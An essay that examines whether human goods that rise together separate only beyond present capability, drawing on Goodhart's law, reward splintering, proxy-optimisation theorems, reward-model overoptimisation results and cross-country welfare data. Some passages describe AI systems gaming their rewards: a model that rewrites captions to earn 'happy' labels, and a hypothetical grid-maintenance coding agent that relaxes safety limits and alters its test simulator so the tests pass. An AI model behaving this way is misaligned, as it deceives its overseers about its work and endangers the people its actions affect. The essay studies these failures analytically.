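# Do human values come apart only at capability levels we have not yet reached?

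## The claim and what would count for or against it

People value both health and pleasure, and the two usually go together. Someone who recovers from a long illness sleeps better, eats with more appetite and sees friends again. The same holds for many other goods, such as knowledge, children or company. A good is anything that people value for itself or treat as worth having. Goods *co-vary* across a set of people, countries, times or possible situations when they rise and fall together across that set.

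AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people would want. One claim in its theory is that the things people value rise and fall together in every state of the world that present technology can bring about, and stop doing so only when something far more capable, such as a superintelligent AI, reshapes the world. Capability here means the range of states that an agent or a society could bring about if it tried. The claim therefore implies a threshold, somewhere above present capability, past which securing one of these things no longer brings most of the others with it, and each has to be secured separately.

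### Alexander's transit map

The clearest source for this picture is *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), though the essay is more cautious than the claim. Alexander starts from the statistical fact that even when two quantities are strongly correlated, the person with the most of one seldom has the most of the other. For example, the person with the strongest grip in a group rarely has the strongest arm.

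He then asks how a child learns the word "happiness". The child sees a millionaire with a loving family, and her father says he must be very happy. She sees a prisoner in chronic pain, and her mother says he must be very sad. Enough of these lessons teach her the word, but they leave open whether it means being satisfied with one's life or often feeling good, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither. Two children could learn different concepts this way and never find out. They would agree that Costa Ricans are happier than North Koreans. They would give different answers only when asked to compare a Finn who is satisfied with life but seldom cheerful with a Costa Rican who is often cheerful but dissatisfied.

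Researchers at Anthropic set up a parallel case with language models in 2026. They first trained two models on different statements of values. One statement attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for America. They then trained both models on the same cheese preferences, and each model extended those preferences to new questions in line with its own statement.

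Alexander thinks that people learn morality in the same way. Everyone trains on ordinary cases, such as stealing from the poor, which is bad, and giving to charity, which is good. Utilitarians (who judge acts by the welfare they produce), deontologists (who judge acts by rules) and religious believers all accept both verdicts. But in Alexander's caricature of these views taken to their limits, the utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer has everyone singing hymns inside enormous jewelled cubes.

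Alexander compares human values to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it makes no difference which line a passenger takes, because they all follow the same route. After West Oakland they split, and the Red Line ends in Richmond while the Green Line ends in Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Someone who has only ridden the shared stretch has never had to choose between the lines. Alexander suggests that people reach the split when they discuss how to arrange the world after a technological singularity has made them nearly omnipotent.

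Values can also diverge within a single person, so the essay bears on human values as such and not only on disputes between moral schools. Alexander describes his own moral sense as an instruction to follow the Red, Green and Yellow Lines all at once. Once the lines separate, every destination repels him because each is far from something he cares about. He doubts that the statistical analogy is strong enough here, since a person with a superb grip still has a good arm, but no believer would pick a universe converted into blissful nerve tissue even as a second choice.

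Alexander links divergence to capability in one passage, where he says that utilitarianism works well enough while creating and destroying people is hard, but splits into rival and equally unattractive doctrines once it becomes easy. He ends by calling it a mercy that humanity has so far stayed where these doctrines agree. But his examples of the Finn and the Costa Rican come from existing countries, so different meanings of happiness have already begun to diverge, and his map analogy gives no way to measure how far. The essay better supports the idea that values diverge much more under conditions further from our own than the idea that they have not yet diverged at all.

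Another objection is that Alexander's evidence is selective. In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Guzey argues that meaning and positive emotion may be negatively correlated across the whole range of lives, and cites company founders and soldiers who describe the same years as both dreadful and deeply meaningful. Guzey then thinks of other lives that are rich in both, and concludes that nobody can survey all the ways of living, so each writer picks the examples that suit the story. This is a fair objection to Alexander's diagrams and to Guzey's own first one. A few vivid lives cannot establish a correlation in either direction, and any claim that two goods are correlated has to specify the set of cases it covers.

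### Armstrong's bundle of features

In *Reward splintering for AI design*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that "happiness" labels a bundle of correlated features: a feeling of contentment, smiling, certain chemicals in the brain, answering "I am happy" in surveys, and being a living creature with a continuous identity, which people leave unstated because it is so obvious. He calls it *model splintering* when the features in such a bundle stop occurring together and the label fits badly. A goal defined in terms of the label then becomes ambiguous too, which Armstrong calls *reward splintering*. The reward is the score that a machine-learning system learns to maximise.

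His worked example is a system that deals with people one after another. After each exchange, the person clicks a button to say whether they were happy or disappointed with it, and the click sets the reward. Suppose the system learns to recognise whether people arrive in a good mood. This helps it predict the clicks and raises no doubt about what the reward is. Next it learns to recognise smiles, and it finds in its records that the people who smiled were almost exactly the people who clicked "happy". The records now fit two goals, getting "happy" clicks and getting smiles. The difference doesn't matter yet, because in all the data so far, whatever produces more of one produces more of the other. Then a smiling person leaves without touching the survey, and a bored one clicks "happy" at random. From then on the two goals require different actions, and the system can't tell from the old data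 which goal is right.

Clicks and smiles are only proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people really want. Armstrong thinks it is fairly easy to decide what a system should do when smiles no longer track happiness. It should go by the feeling, because people value happiness as an inner state. Another of his examples is harder because people care about both of the goals involved. A system acts as police officer and social worker, and is rewarded both for making people happy and for enforcing the law. Its training includes cases about happiness in which no law is at stake, and cases about law in which nobody fills in a happiness survey. Then it meets a case in which enforcing the law will make someone miserable, and its training doesn't determine how to weigh the two goals. Armstrong adds that further learning can sometimes solve this problem. The system might work out that its programmers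 approve of both happiness and law enforcement, and use their approval to weigh one against the other.

A system can break a correlation through its own power as well as by running into new situations, and this begins to support the idea of a capability threshold. In Filan's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a toy model with pictures of faces, in which the smiling faces were captioned "happy" and the others "sad". A system rewarded for "happy" pictures had no need to distinguish the face from the caption. Once it could change the text, it produced unsmiling faces captioned "happy". The correlation had held only because the system could not make such pictures before.

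Armstrong also proposes a measure of how far a reward has splintered. For each goal that fits the old data, take the most that the system could achieve by pursuing that goal alone, and average these figures, giving more weight to goals that fit better. Then subtract the most that it could achieve by pursuing the weighted average of the goals. If V(R) is the highest expected value of a reward R that any course of action attains, and the weights w add up to one, the gap is

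Σ wᵢ V(Rᵢ) − V(Σ wᵢ Rᵢ).

The gap is never negative, because one action chosen to serve every goal cannot do better on average than separate actions each chosen for a single goal. Suppose a weak system has two options, 10 smiles with 9 clicks or 9 smiles with 10 clicks, and both goals have equal weight. Each goal alone yields 10, the best compromise averages 9.5, and the gap is 0.5. A stronger system has two more options, 100 smiles with no clicks and 100 clicks with no smiles. Each goal alone now yields 100, the best compromise averages 50, and the gap is 50. If the system could also produce 100 of both, the gap would be zero, so more power does not necessarily widen the gap.

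Armstrong thinks some splintering is already happening. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, describes it as "all around us". Parliaments spend much of their time clarifying concepts for new situations, and medicine has already split the meaning of "death". A more modest example comes from machine learning, where a program that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in medical images had learned to detect the drains that doctors insert to treat them.

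In 1945 Friedrich Waismann used the name "open texture" for the way a word's established use leaves some possible cases undecided. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, discuss Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother". Adoption and stepmothers aside, people could once assume that the same woman produced the egg, carried the child and reared it. Technology can divide these roles among three women, and then there is no answer to which one is the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts regard such cases as easy to remedy, since speakers can decide the new case, let the word take on several senses, or coin a term such as "gestational mother". But a claim about values also has to deal with the loss of a good that used to arrive together with another, which changing the language does not bring back.

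### Why alignment researchers care

Researchers would like to infer how a powerful AI will behave from how a weaker one behaves. Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, sets out the reason for doubting that they can. A slightly wrong goal may track the right one while a system searches a small space of possibilities, and lose track of it when the system searches much harder through a much larger space. If that is so, an AI with slightly wrong values could look safe throughout the period in which people were still able to correct it. Carlsmith adds that someone needs to say a lot more about when and why the correlation fails. (The further thesis that such a future would contain almost nothing of value goes by the name of value fragility.)

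The dispute affects how people interpret experiments on present systems. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that language models they had tuned to write flawed code also declared themselves Nazis and misbehaved in other ways, which suggests that good behaviours are correlated inside these models too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the result in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a section of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider it minor good news that matters little for superintelligence, because many things correlate with real goodness but sometimes diverge from it greatly, and whatever a model has learned is probably one of those things.

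Others give more weight to how current models behave. OpenAI reported in 2026 that devoting a small share of training to beneficial traits improved a model's behaviour well beyond the training examples. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) judged that more capable models had so far also been better aligned, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, objects to observers who treat every incident of bad behaviour as evidence but learn nothing from the good behaviour in between. Good behaviour today is weak evidence about more capable models if human values come apart only above some capability threshold. If that claim is false, human history already contains cases where goods separated, and researchers can study how people coped with them.

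### Degrees of coming apart

Values can "come apart" in several ways, and evidence for a mild one does not establish a severe one. Two goods are *separable* when people can have one without the other. Health and pleasure are separable, since a patient can regain full health through a month of miserable treatment. Goods are *diverging* when one rises while the other does not, as would happen if people in a country lived longer every decade but enjoyed their days no more than before. They are *opposed* when getting more of one means losing some of the other, as when a drinker's pleasant evenings damage his liver.

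Data can easily mislead about which of these holds. Households with higher incomes both spend more and save more, so spending and saving rise together across the population, even though no household can save a dollar it has spent. Divergence over time doesn't prove opposition either, because the good that failed to rise may have stalled for unrelated reasons.

A *reached* state has actually occurred. A *reachable* state is one that present technology could produce, whether or not anyone has chosen it. For example, a country in which one group of women bears all the children and a different group raises them is reachable, though no such country has existed. The claim is about reachable states, but statistics come only from reached ones, which are not a representative sample because people mostly avoid states in which they would lose something they value. Two goods may have stayed together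 in every record because nobody was able to separate them or because nobody wanted to, and only the first explanation would support a capability threshold.

We can use arguments and thought experiments to study capability levels we have not yet reached. Nick Bostrom likens the study of extreme futures to a "philosophical particle accelerator" that lets people examine the basic constituents of their values (quoted in Hammerton's 2024 review of *Deep Utopia*). Imagined cases can show that two goods are distinct, but not how much technology it would take before anyone had to choose between them.

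### A strong version and a moderate one

The strong version of the claim is that goods never separate below a capability level we have not yet reached. If any separation counts, the patient with the wretched treatment already refutes it. A more charitable reading is limited to lasting conditions that affect many people: no technology now in use lets a population go on getting one good without another that used to come with it. A single well-documented technology that does so would refute this reading, provided that people value both goods and that neither is just a proxy for the other. A divergence between survey clicks and smiles, for example, would not be enough.

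On the moderate version, goods do separate below the threshold, but mildly and correctably, and severe or permanent separation happens only at much greater capability. A separation is mild if the people affected think they have lost little of the missing good. It is correctable if, once they notice, they can recover that good with the means they have and without giving up what they gained. A large separation that persisted after people had noticed it and tried to undo it would refute this version. Cases in which people noticed a loss and recovered what they had lost would support it. A separation that people notice and decide to keep is harder to classify, since they may have judged the loss acceptable or may have stopped missing what they lost.

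Both versions also require a threshold, a marked change somewhere above the present level of capability. If separations had grown a little larger with each major technology, all of them so far might still be mild and correctable, as the moderate version requires, but the next would continue the trend rather than start something new. In terms of Armstrong's measure, a gap that stayed small while people's options multiplied would be evidence for a threshold, and a gap that had been widening all along would be evidence against one.

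## Why goods that rise together can separate when more becomes possible

Two goods can rise together for different reasons, and what happens to them as capability grows depends on the reason. Suppose healthier people are usually more cheerful. Health may be one of many things that make people cheerful, money may buy both, or the two may be linked only under the conditions people have lived in so far. In the first case, people who pursue health much harder will still become more cheerful. In the other two, pursuing health hard enough could leave them less cheerful than before.

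### Imperfect correlation

Alexander took his statistical starting point from *Why the tails come apart* by Gregory Lewis (2014). Lewis notes that the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet many thousands of taller American men do not play in the league. He explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two traits are unrelated. Each trait is measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for distance from the average. For every 10 people who are 4 units above average in intelligence, about 500 are 3 units above. Probably none of the 10 is as much as 2 units above average in conscientiousness, but about a dozen of the 500 are. Those dozen have a combined score of 5, while a typical person in the more intelligent group has 4. So the richest people in this model are not the most intelligent, although more intelligence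 always increases wealth.

The same arithmetic applies to two goods. Suppose both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. On average, people then have 0.9 times as much of the second good as of the first. People with 2 of the first have an average of 1.8 of the second, a shortfall of 0.2, while people with 6 have an average of 5.4, a shortfall of 0.6. Individuals vary around these averages by the same amount at both levels. About 95 per cent of people with 6 of the first good have between 4.5 and 6.3 of the second.

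The shortfall grows, but the second good keeps rising. Someone who could choose the healthiest of a million lives would get about 4.9 units of health and, at this correlation, about 4.4 units of cheerfulness. Even at a correlation of 0.5, someone with 4 units of one good would get about 2 of the other, which is more than about 98 per cent of people have. (Lewis gives the second example but calls the 0.5 an R-square. His calculation uses it as the plain correlation, so one quantity accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other, not the half he states.) Imperfect correlation alone is therefore no reason to expect disaster. It also creates no threshold, since the shortfall is a tenth of x at every level.

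Lewis also considers hidden trade-offs, such as when a tennis player works so much on her serve that she neglects the rest of her game. He guesses that such trade-offs are common, but doubts that they could explain a pattern found almost everywhere. They are the greater danger for human values, because they can make one good fall as another rises.

### A shared cause and a frontier

Suppose a society has resources R and devotes a share s of them to one good and the rest to another:

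a = sR, b = (1 − s)R.

In a group of many such societies, resources range evenly from 1 to 100. All of them want both goods, so each chooses a share between 0.4 and 0.6. Richer societies have more of both, and the correlation between a and b is about 0.9, as in the previous example. Among societies with resources of exactly 100, the correlation is −1, because they lie on a *frontier*, where no society can increase one good without reducing the other. Every society faces this trade-off at its own level of resources, but the goods still rise together across societies because greater resources increase both. National income is a familiar shared cause of this kind.

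A society can reach 100 of a only by setting s = 1, which leaves b at zero, and someone who wants only a will do this. A straight line fitted to the full data would instead predict about 92 of b, though no society in the data has more than 60 of a. The data don't show b falling to zero because every society in them wanted both goods.

The choice of sample can reverse a correlation. A commenter on Lewis's post gives the example of the SAT, an American university entrance test. Across all test-takers, people with higher maths scores tend to have higher verbal scores. Within a single university, according to the commenter, the correlation is negative because universities tend to admit students with similar totals. Holding the total roughly constant has the same effect as holding R constant.

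Greater capability can mean more resources or more control over how to divide them, and these have different effects. A farmer who keeps sheep only for the wool also produces mutton, and a bigger flock yields more of both. Once a factory can make the fibre without sheep, making more fibre no longer produces any mutton. In the model, if technology confines s to between 0.4 and 0.6, even someone who wants only a ends up with 40 of b when R is 100. By Armstrong's measure, the gap between the two goals is 10 in that case, and it rises to 50 when s can take any value. A good can also survive because it is useful. An employer who cares only about output has a reason to keep workers healthy for as long as output depends on them. But a technology that removes such a link can arrive at any time, so this mechanism suggests many small thresholds, one for each link, more than it suggests a single large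 one in the future.

How bad it is to end up with none of b depends on how people value the two goods. If a unit of a always makes up for a lost unit of b, an even split of 100 units and 100 units of a alone are both worth 100, so nothing is lost. If value is √a + √b, the even split gives about 14.1 and a alone gives 10. If value is a × b, the even split gives 2,500 and a alone gives 0. The correlation between a and b is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to tell which is right.

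### A change of regime

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. The best-known version of Goodhart's law is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is about proxies, but it also applies when people pursue one good and count on another to follow.

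*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can separate from the goal it stands for. In *regressional* Goodhart, the two are imperfectly correlated, so selecting for a high measure also selects for error. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection leads to states so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention breaks the relationship. For example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills may raise scores on two tests and weaken the correlation between them. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the separation comes from other people's reactions. In the standard story, which may be a legend, the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

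Extremal Goodhart has two forms. In one, a single rule holds throughout, but people have learned too simple a version of it. Suppose b = a − 0.01a², and nobody has ever had more than 10 of a. Within that range, a straight line fits almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.999. But b peaks at 25 when a is 50, returns to zero when a is 100, and is negative beyond that. Imperfect correlation never produces a reversal like this. A researcher with precise enough data could still detect the slight curve before anyone went past 10.

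In the other form, the rule changes at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. Someone who had learned the low-altitude rule perfectly would still be wrong higher up, however much low-altitude data they had. This form comes closest to goods that stay together up to some level of capability and then separate. The example shows that such a threshold is possible, but to show that human values have one, someone would have to identify what changes at the boundary.

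### When an objective leaves goods out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) generalises the problem of dividing resources. In its model, a person always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. Each attribute has a minimum level. A robot maximises a proxy that mentions only some of the attributes. The first theorem is that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. The proof is that otherwise the robot could lower an unmentioned attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, and score higher on the proxy.

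The result need not be bad, since the floor might be comfortable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any such proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off. The first is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This excludes goods that substitute perfectly for each other, as when a unit of a always makes up for a unit of b. The second is that at least one attribute the proxy leaves out has a floor low enough for things to get very bad before it is reached.

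Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are near 7.1 and diversity and well-being are at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that optimisation eventually left the total lower than at the start, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

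In this example the final loss is small, less than 2 points relative to the start, because no attribute falls below zero. Optimising a partial objective can first help and then harm wherever returns diminish, but for the result to be ruinous, attributes must also be able to fall very low. The theorem does not tie the turning point to any particular level of capability. In this example it comes when all four attributes are equal, which a modestly capable system might reach.

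The paper's remedies help show when a separation can be corrected. If the robot must hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. Things also improve if the person can keep replacing the proxy with one that mentions whatever matters most at the time, provided that the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and does not interfere with the updates. The speed of change matters as well as its extent, since a society could lose a good because it had no time to notice, even if it had every means of restoring it.

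An objective can also go wrong by slightly overrating something useful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward M for reaching a final goal, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state that gives no reward. To reach the goal, it must pass through an intermediate state that has no value of its own. Suppose the proxy gives M/20 for each moment in the intermediate state. If each visit to the goal takes a thousand moments, pursuing it yields M/1,000 per moment on average, so an agent that maximises the average proxy reward stays in the intermediate state. This result depends on final rewards being large and rare, but it doesn't require extreme search.

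### Rare, large errors

How far a proxy can mislead depends on how its errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They work out what happens to G when someone keeps only the options with the highest M. For most of their theorems, they assume that the error is independent of the goal.

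In a hypothetical set of a million pastimes, health benefits range evenly from 0 to 1. The pleasure of each pastime equals its health benefit, except that one in 10,000 works like a drug and gives an extra 2 to 10 units of pleasure, regardless of its health benefit. Across the whole set, the correlation between pleasure and health benefit is about 0.98. The average health benefit is 0.99 among the 10,000 most pleasant pastimes and 0.95 among the 1,000 most pleasant. The 100 most pleasant are all drug-like, and their average health benefit is 0.5, the same as for the whole set. A survey of a few hundred ordinary pastimes would probably include none of the drug-like ones.

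El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for whole families of distributions. If the goal and the error are both normal, the goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law (which makes very large errors much more common than a bell curve does), the goal rises and then falls towards its ordinary average. Their rule of thumb for the power-law case is that selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive when the measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent takes a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal instead, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 keeps the measure informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. Two pairs of goods with the same correlation could therefore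 behave very differently under strong selection.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and classifies cases by what happens to the goal as selection becomes extreme.

| Case | The goal under extreme selection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Reaches its maximum, and the measure stays informative | Extreme values are much more common for the goal than for the error |
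| Benign | Reaches its maximum, though its correlation with the measure shrinks to zero | Goal and error are both normal |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | The goal has an upper limit and large errors strike at random |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | The largest errors occur where the goal is lowest |

Two normally distributed goods with a correlation of 0.9 are a benign case. The drug-like pastimes are a weak case of separation, since health falls only to its average. In a strong case, extreme pleasure would go with unusually poor health. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors are more likely when the goal is low. In one version, doubling the score that an option must reach cuts the expected goal to a quarter. In another, with fewer very large errors, it cuts the goal to an eighth. So we need to know whether large errors occur in good states or bad ones, as well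 as how common they are.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such errors can arise when a system changes the people it serves. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already consumed. The measure used to rank algorithms gives the user's original taste as much weight as 50 past items, when the correct figure is 5. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm scored 56,539 on the goal, while the one the measure ranked highest scored 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this as compelling evidence about real systems, and they are right, because the simulated user is so artificial.

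Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the favourable cases require narrow conditions. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. The argument about the default is weak, because the strong case also has conditions, and the lack of a proof that errors are harmless does not make it likely that the largest errors fall in the worst states. The claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance is better supported. It also undermines a confident version of the threshold claim, because it implies that nobody can be sure the breaking point lies above the present level of capability.

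### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, link the damage to capability more directly. They consider an agent that optimises a fixed objective defined over outcomes, and compare two robots. One behaves randomly, without training, and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random objective, so it will rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance levels of these two robots.

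Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. If it acted at random, it would be unlikely to get a change accepted. Suppose instead that it is very capable and is rewarded for few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid is now at risk of a disastrous blackout. The designers could forbid this trick once they knew of it, but the researchers argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

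Their first theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the designer's true preferences the objective must contain if a fully capable agent is to avoid catastrophe. In simplified form,

information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D measures the distance between the safety threshold and the performance that comes from optimising an arbitrary objective, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Roughly, the objective has to specify a safe outcome, and then many more in case the agent cannot reach that one.

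Whether the minimum is too large to be feasible depends on the numbers. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective yields about 0.001, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many digital photographs. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, which would be infeasible.

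The assumptions matter even more. The theorem treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so someone who knew that a thriving city was good would have no idea whether the same city with one more tree was good. People's values don't work this way. A second theorem allows some generalisation by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum stays large, because similar outcomes are about equally hard to reach. But if a group is as broad as "everyone is well fed", a capable agent could nearly always reach some member of it, so p is close to 1 and most of the minimum disappears. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a limitation and leave richer kinds of generalisation to later work.

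By the third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, some objective and some limited degree of optimisation together do better than uninformed behaviour, however little information the designer can convey. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies might turn out better than others. Combined with the earlier results, it implies that an incomplete objective can help when a weak agent pursues it and be ruinous when a very capable one does, as the threshold claim predicts. But the theorem doesn't locate the turning point, which could be well below the present level of capability for some objectives and well above it for others.

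### Curves measured in AI training

Researchers have measured this rise and fall in AI training. Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its outputs, then optimised language models against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself to earn higher scores.

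With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from their original distribution, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone by d = α/β, twice as far out. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Regressional Goodhart in its simplest form cannot account for the fall, as they point out, because under it the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score.

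Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold score. More surprisingly, when Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the difference between proxy and gold scores hardly changed. In this range, a more capable model did not exploit the proxy's flaws any sooner. This is mild evidence against a simple link between capability and separation, though both models are tiny by present standards.

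Some later methods train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues found over-optimisation in these methods too. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described their results well. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require an explicit score to exploit.

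Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how far better information postpones the turn. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. In their theory, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

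√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted distance from the original model (the square of d above). Searching harder helps only until K reaches about log M. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others.

The predicted dependence on M accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores. It still accounted for about 95 per cent when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed a third of the preferences. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, so it is more certain that peak scores grow slowly with M than that they follow this exact formula. If the formula is right, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent.

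In these experiments, the turning point depends on how hard the system searches relative to how much it has learned about the goal. Small models had already passed it, so over-optimisation does not require superintelligence. But the proxy and gold scores both estimate the same thing, the quality of an answer, so the curves cannot refute the strong version of the claim.

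## National income and the other things people want

Comparisons between countries provide the best evidence that the things people want increase together. People in rich countries generally live longer, lose fewer children, spend more years at school and have cleaner water than people in poor ones. Economists usually measure a country's income by its gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of everything it produces in a year divided by its population.

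Simon Kuznets, the pioneer of national accounting, warned in 1934 that a nation's income is a poor guide to its welfare. If GDP rose while health did not, that could just mean that GDP was a bad measure of welfare. The claim about human values depends on how consumption, health, leisure, safety and other goods change relative to one another as countries get richer. GDP is still useful for testing this claim, as a rough measure of the resources a society can divide among these goods.

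### Four goods in a single figure

In *Beyond GDP?*, the economists Jones and Klenow (2016) combine consumption, life expectancy, leisure and equality into one number. They imagine someone who will live a whole life as a random resident of some country, without knowing whether that life will be rich or poor, long or short. They then ask what fraction of American consumption would make a random life in the United States as attractive as one in, say, France. They call this fraction λ, or consumption-equivalent welfare. If λ is 0.9 for France, a random French life is as good as a random American life with 10 per cent less consumption at every age.

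In the simplest version, log λ is the sum of four differences between the country and the United States, in longevity, average consumption, leisure and inequality:

log λ = u(e − e₀)/e₀ + log(c/c₀) + (v − v₀) − ½(σ² − σ₀²).

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure, and σ is the standard deviation of log consumption across the population. The subscript 0 marks the American figures. The logarithms are natural, so a small difference such as 0.1 means roughly 10 per cent. u is the value of a year of life in the country. Jones and Klenow set its scale by assuming that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth 6 million dollars, which is in line with other estimates. Inequality lowers λ because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person.

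In 2007 France's GDP per person was 70 per cent of America's and its consumption per person was about 65 per cent, but France did better than America on the other three goods.

| | France | United States | Contribution to log λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person (US = 100) | 65 | 100 | −0.438 |
| Life expectancy in years | 80.8 | 77.8 | +0.176 |
| Annual hours worked per person | 613 | 836 | +0.067 |
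| Standard deviation of log consumption | 0.471 | 0.658 | +0.106 |
| Total | | | −0.089 |

A total of −0.089 makes λ about 0.915, so France is much closer to the United States in welfare than in income. A more detailed calculation from household surveys for 2005, which also counts inequality in leisure, gives 92 per cent.

Across the 13 countries for which Jones and Klenow had such surveys, log welfare and log GDP per person have a correlation of 0.98. Yet the median gap between the two measures is about 35 per cent, and it stays between 30 and 45 per cent under other assumptions about people's preferences and the value of life. The correlation is high despite these gaps because incomes in the sample differ by a factor of more than 64. The gaps are still large enough to change the order of countries with similar incomes. Income per person was 37 per cent of the American level in Russia and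 29 per cent in Mexico, but life expectancy was 67 years in Russia and 74 in Mexico, and the welfare measure puts Russia slightly below Mexico. With cruder data on 152 countries, the correlation is still 0.96.

Part of this correlation is built in, because consumption is the largest part of GDP and also enters the welfare measure directly. As a rough check, we can use the published breakdown to leave out consumption and add up only the contributions of longevity, leisure and equality. Their total has a correlation of about 0.63 with log income across the 13 countries. That figure is probably too low, because the formula values a year of life less in poor countries and so gives too little weight to early deaths there. Life expectancy alone has a correlation of about 0.9 with log income in the same countries. The goods do rise together, but less closely than the 0.98 correlation suggests.

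A combined figure can also hide what its components would show, that one good has risen while another has fallen. Between 1980 and 2007 Botswana's income per person grew by 6.3 per cent a year, while AIDS cut its life expectancy from 60.5 years to 52.1. By this measure its welfare still grew by 2.9 per cent a year, because the formula lets extra consumption make up for lost years of life. Jones and Klenow also leave out illness, crime, political freedom and the natural environment, so their correlation is not evidence about any of these.

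### An index without income

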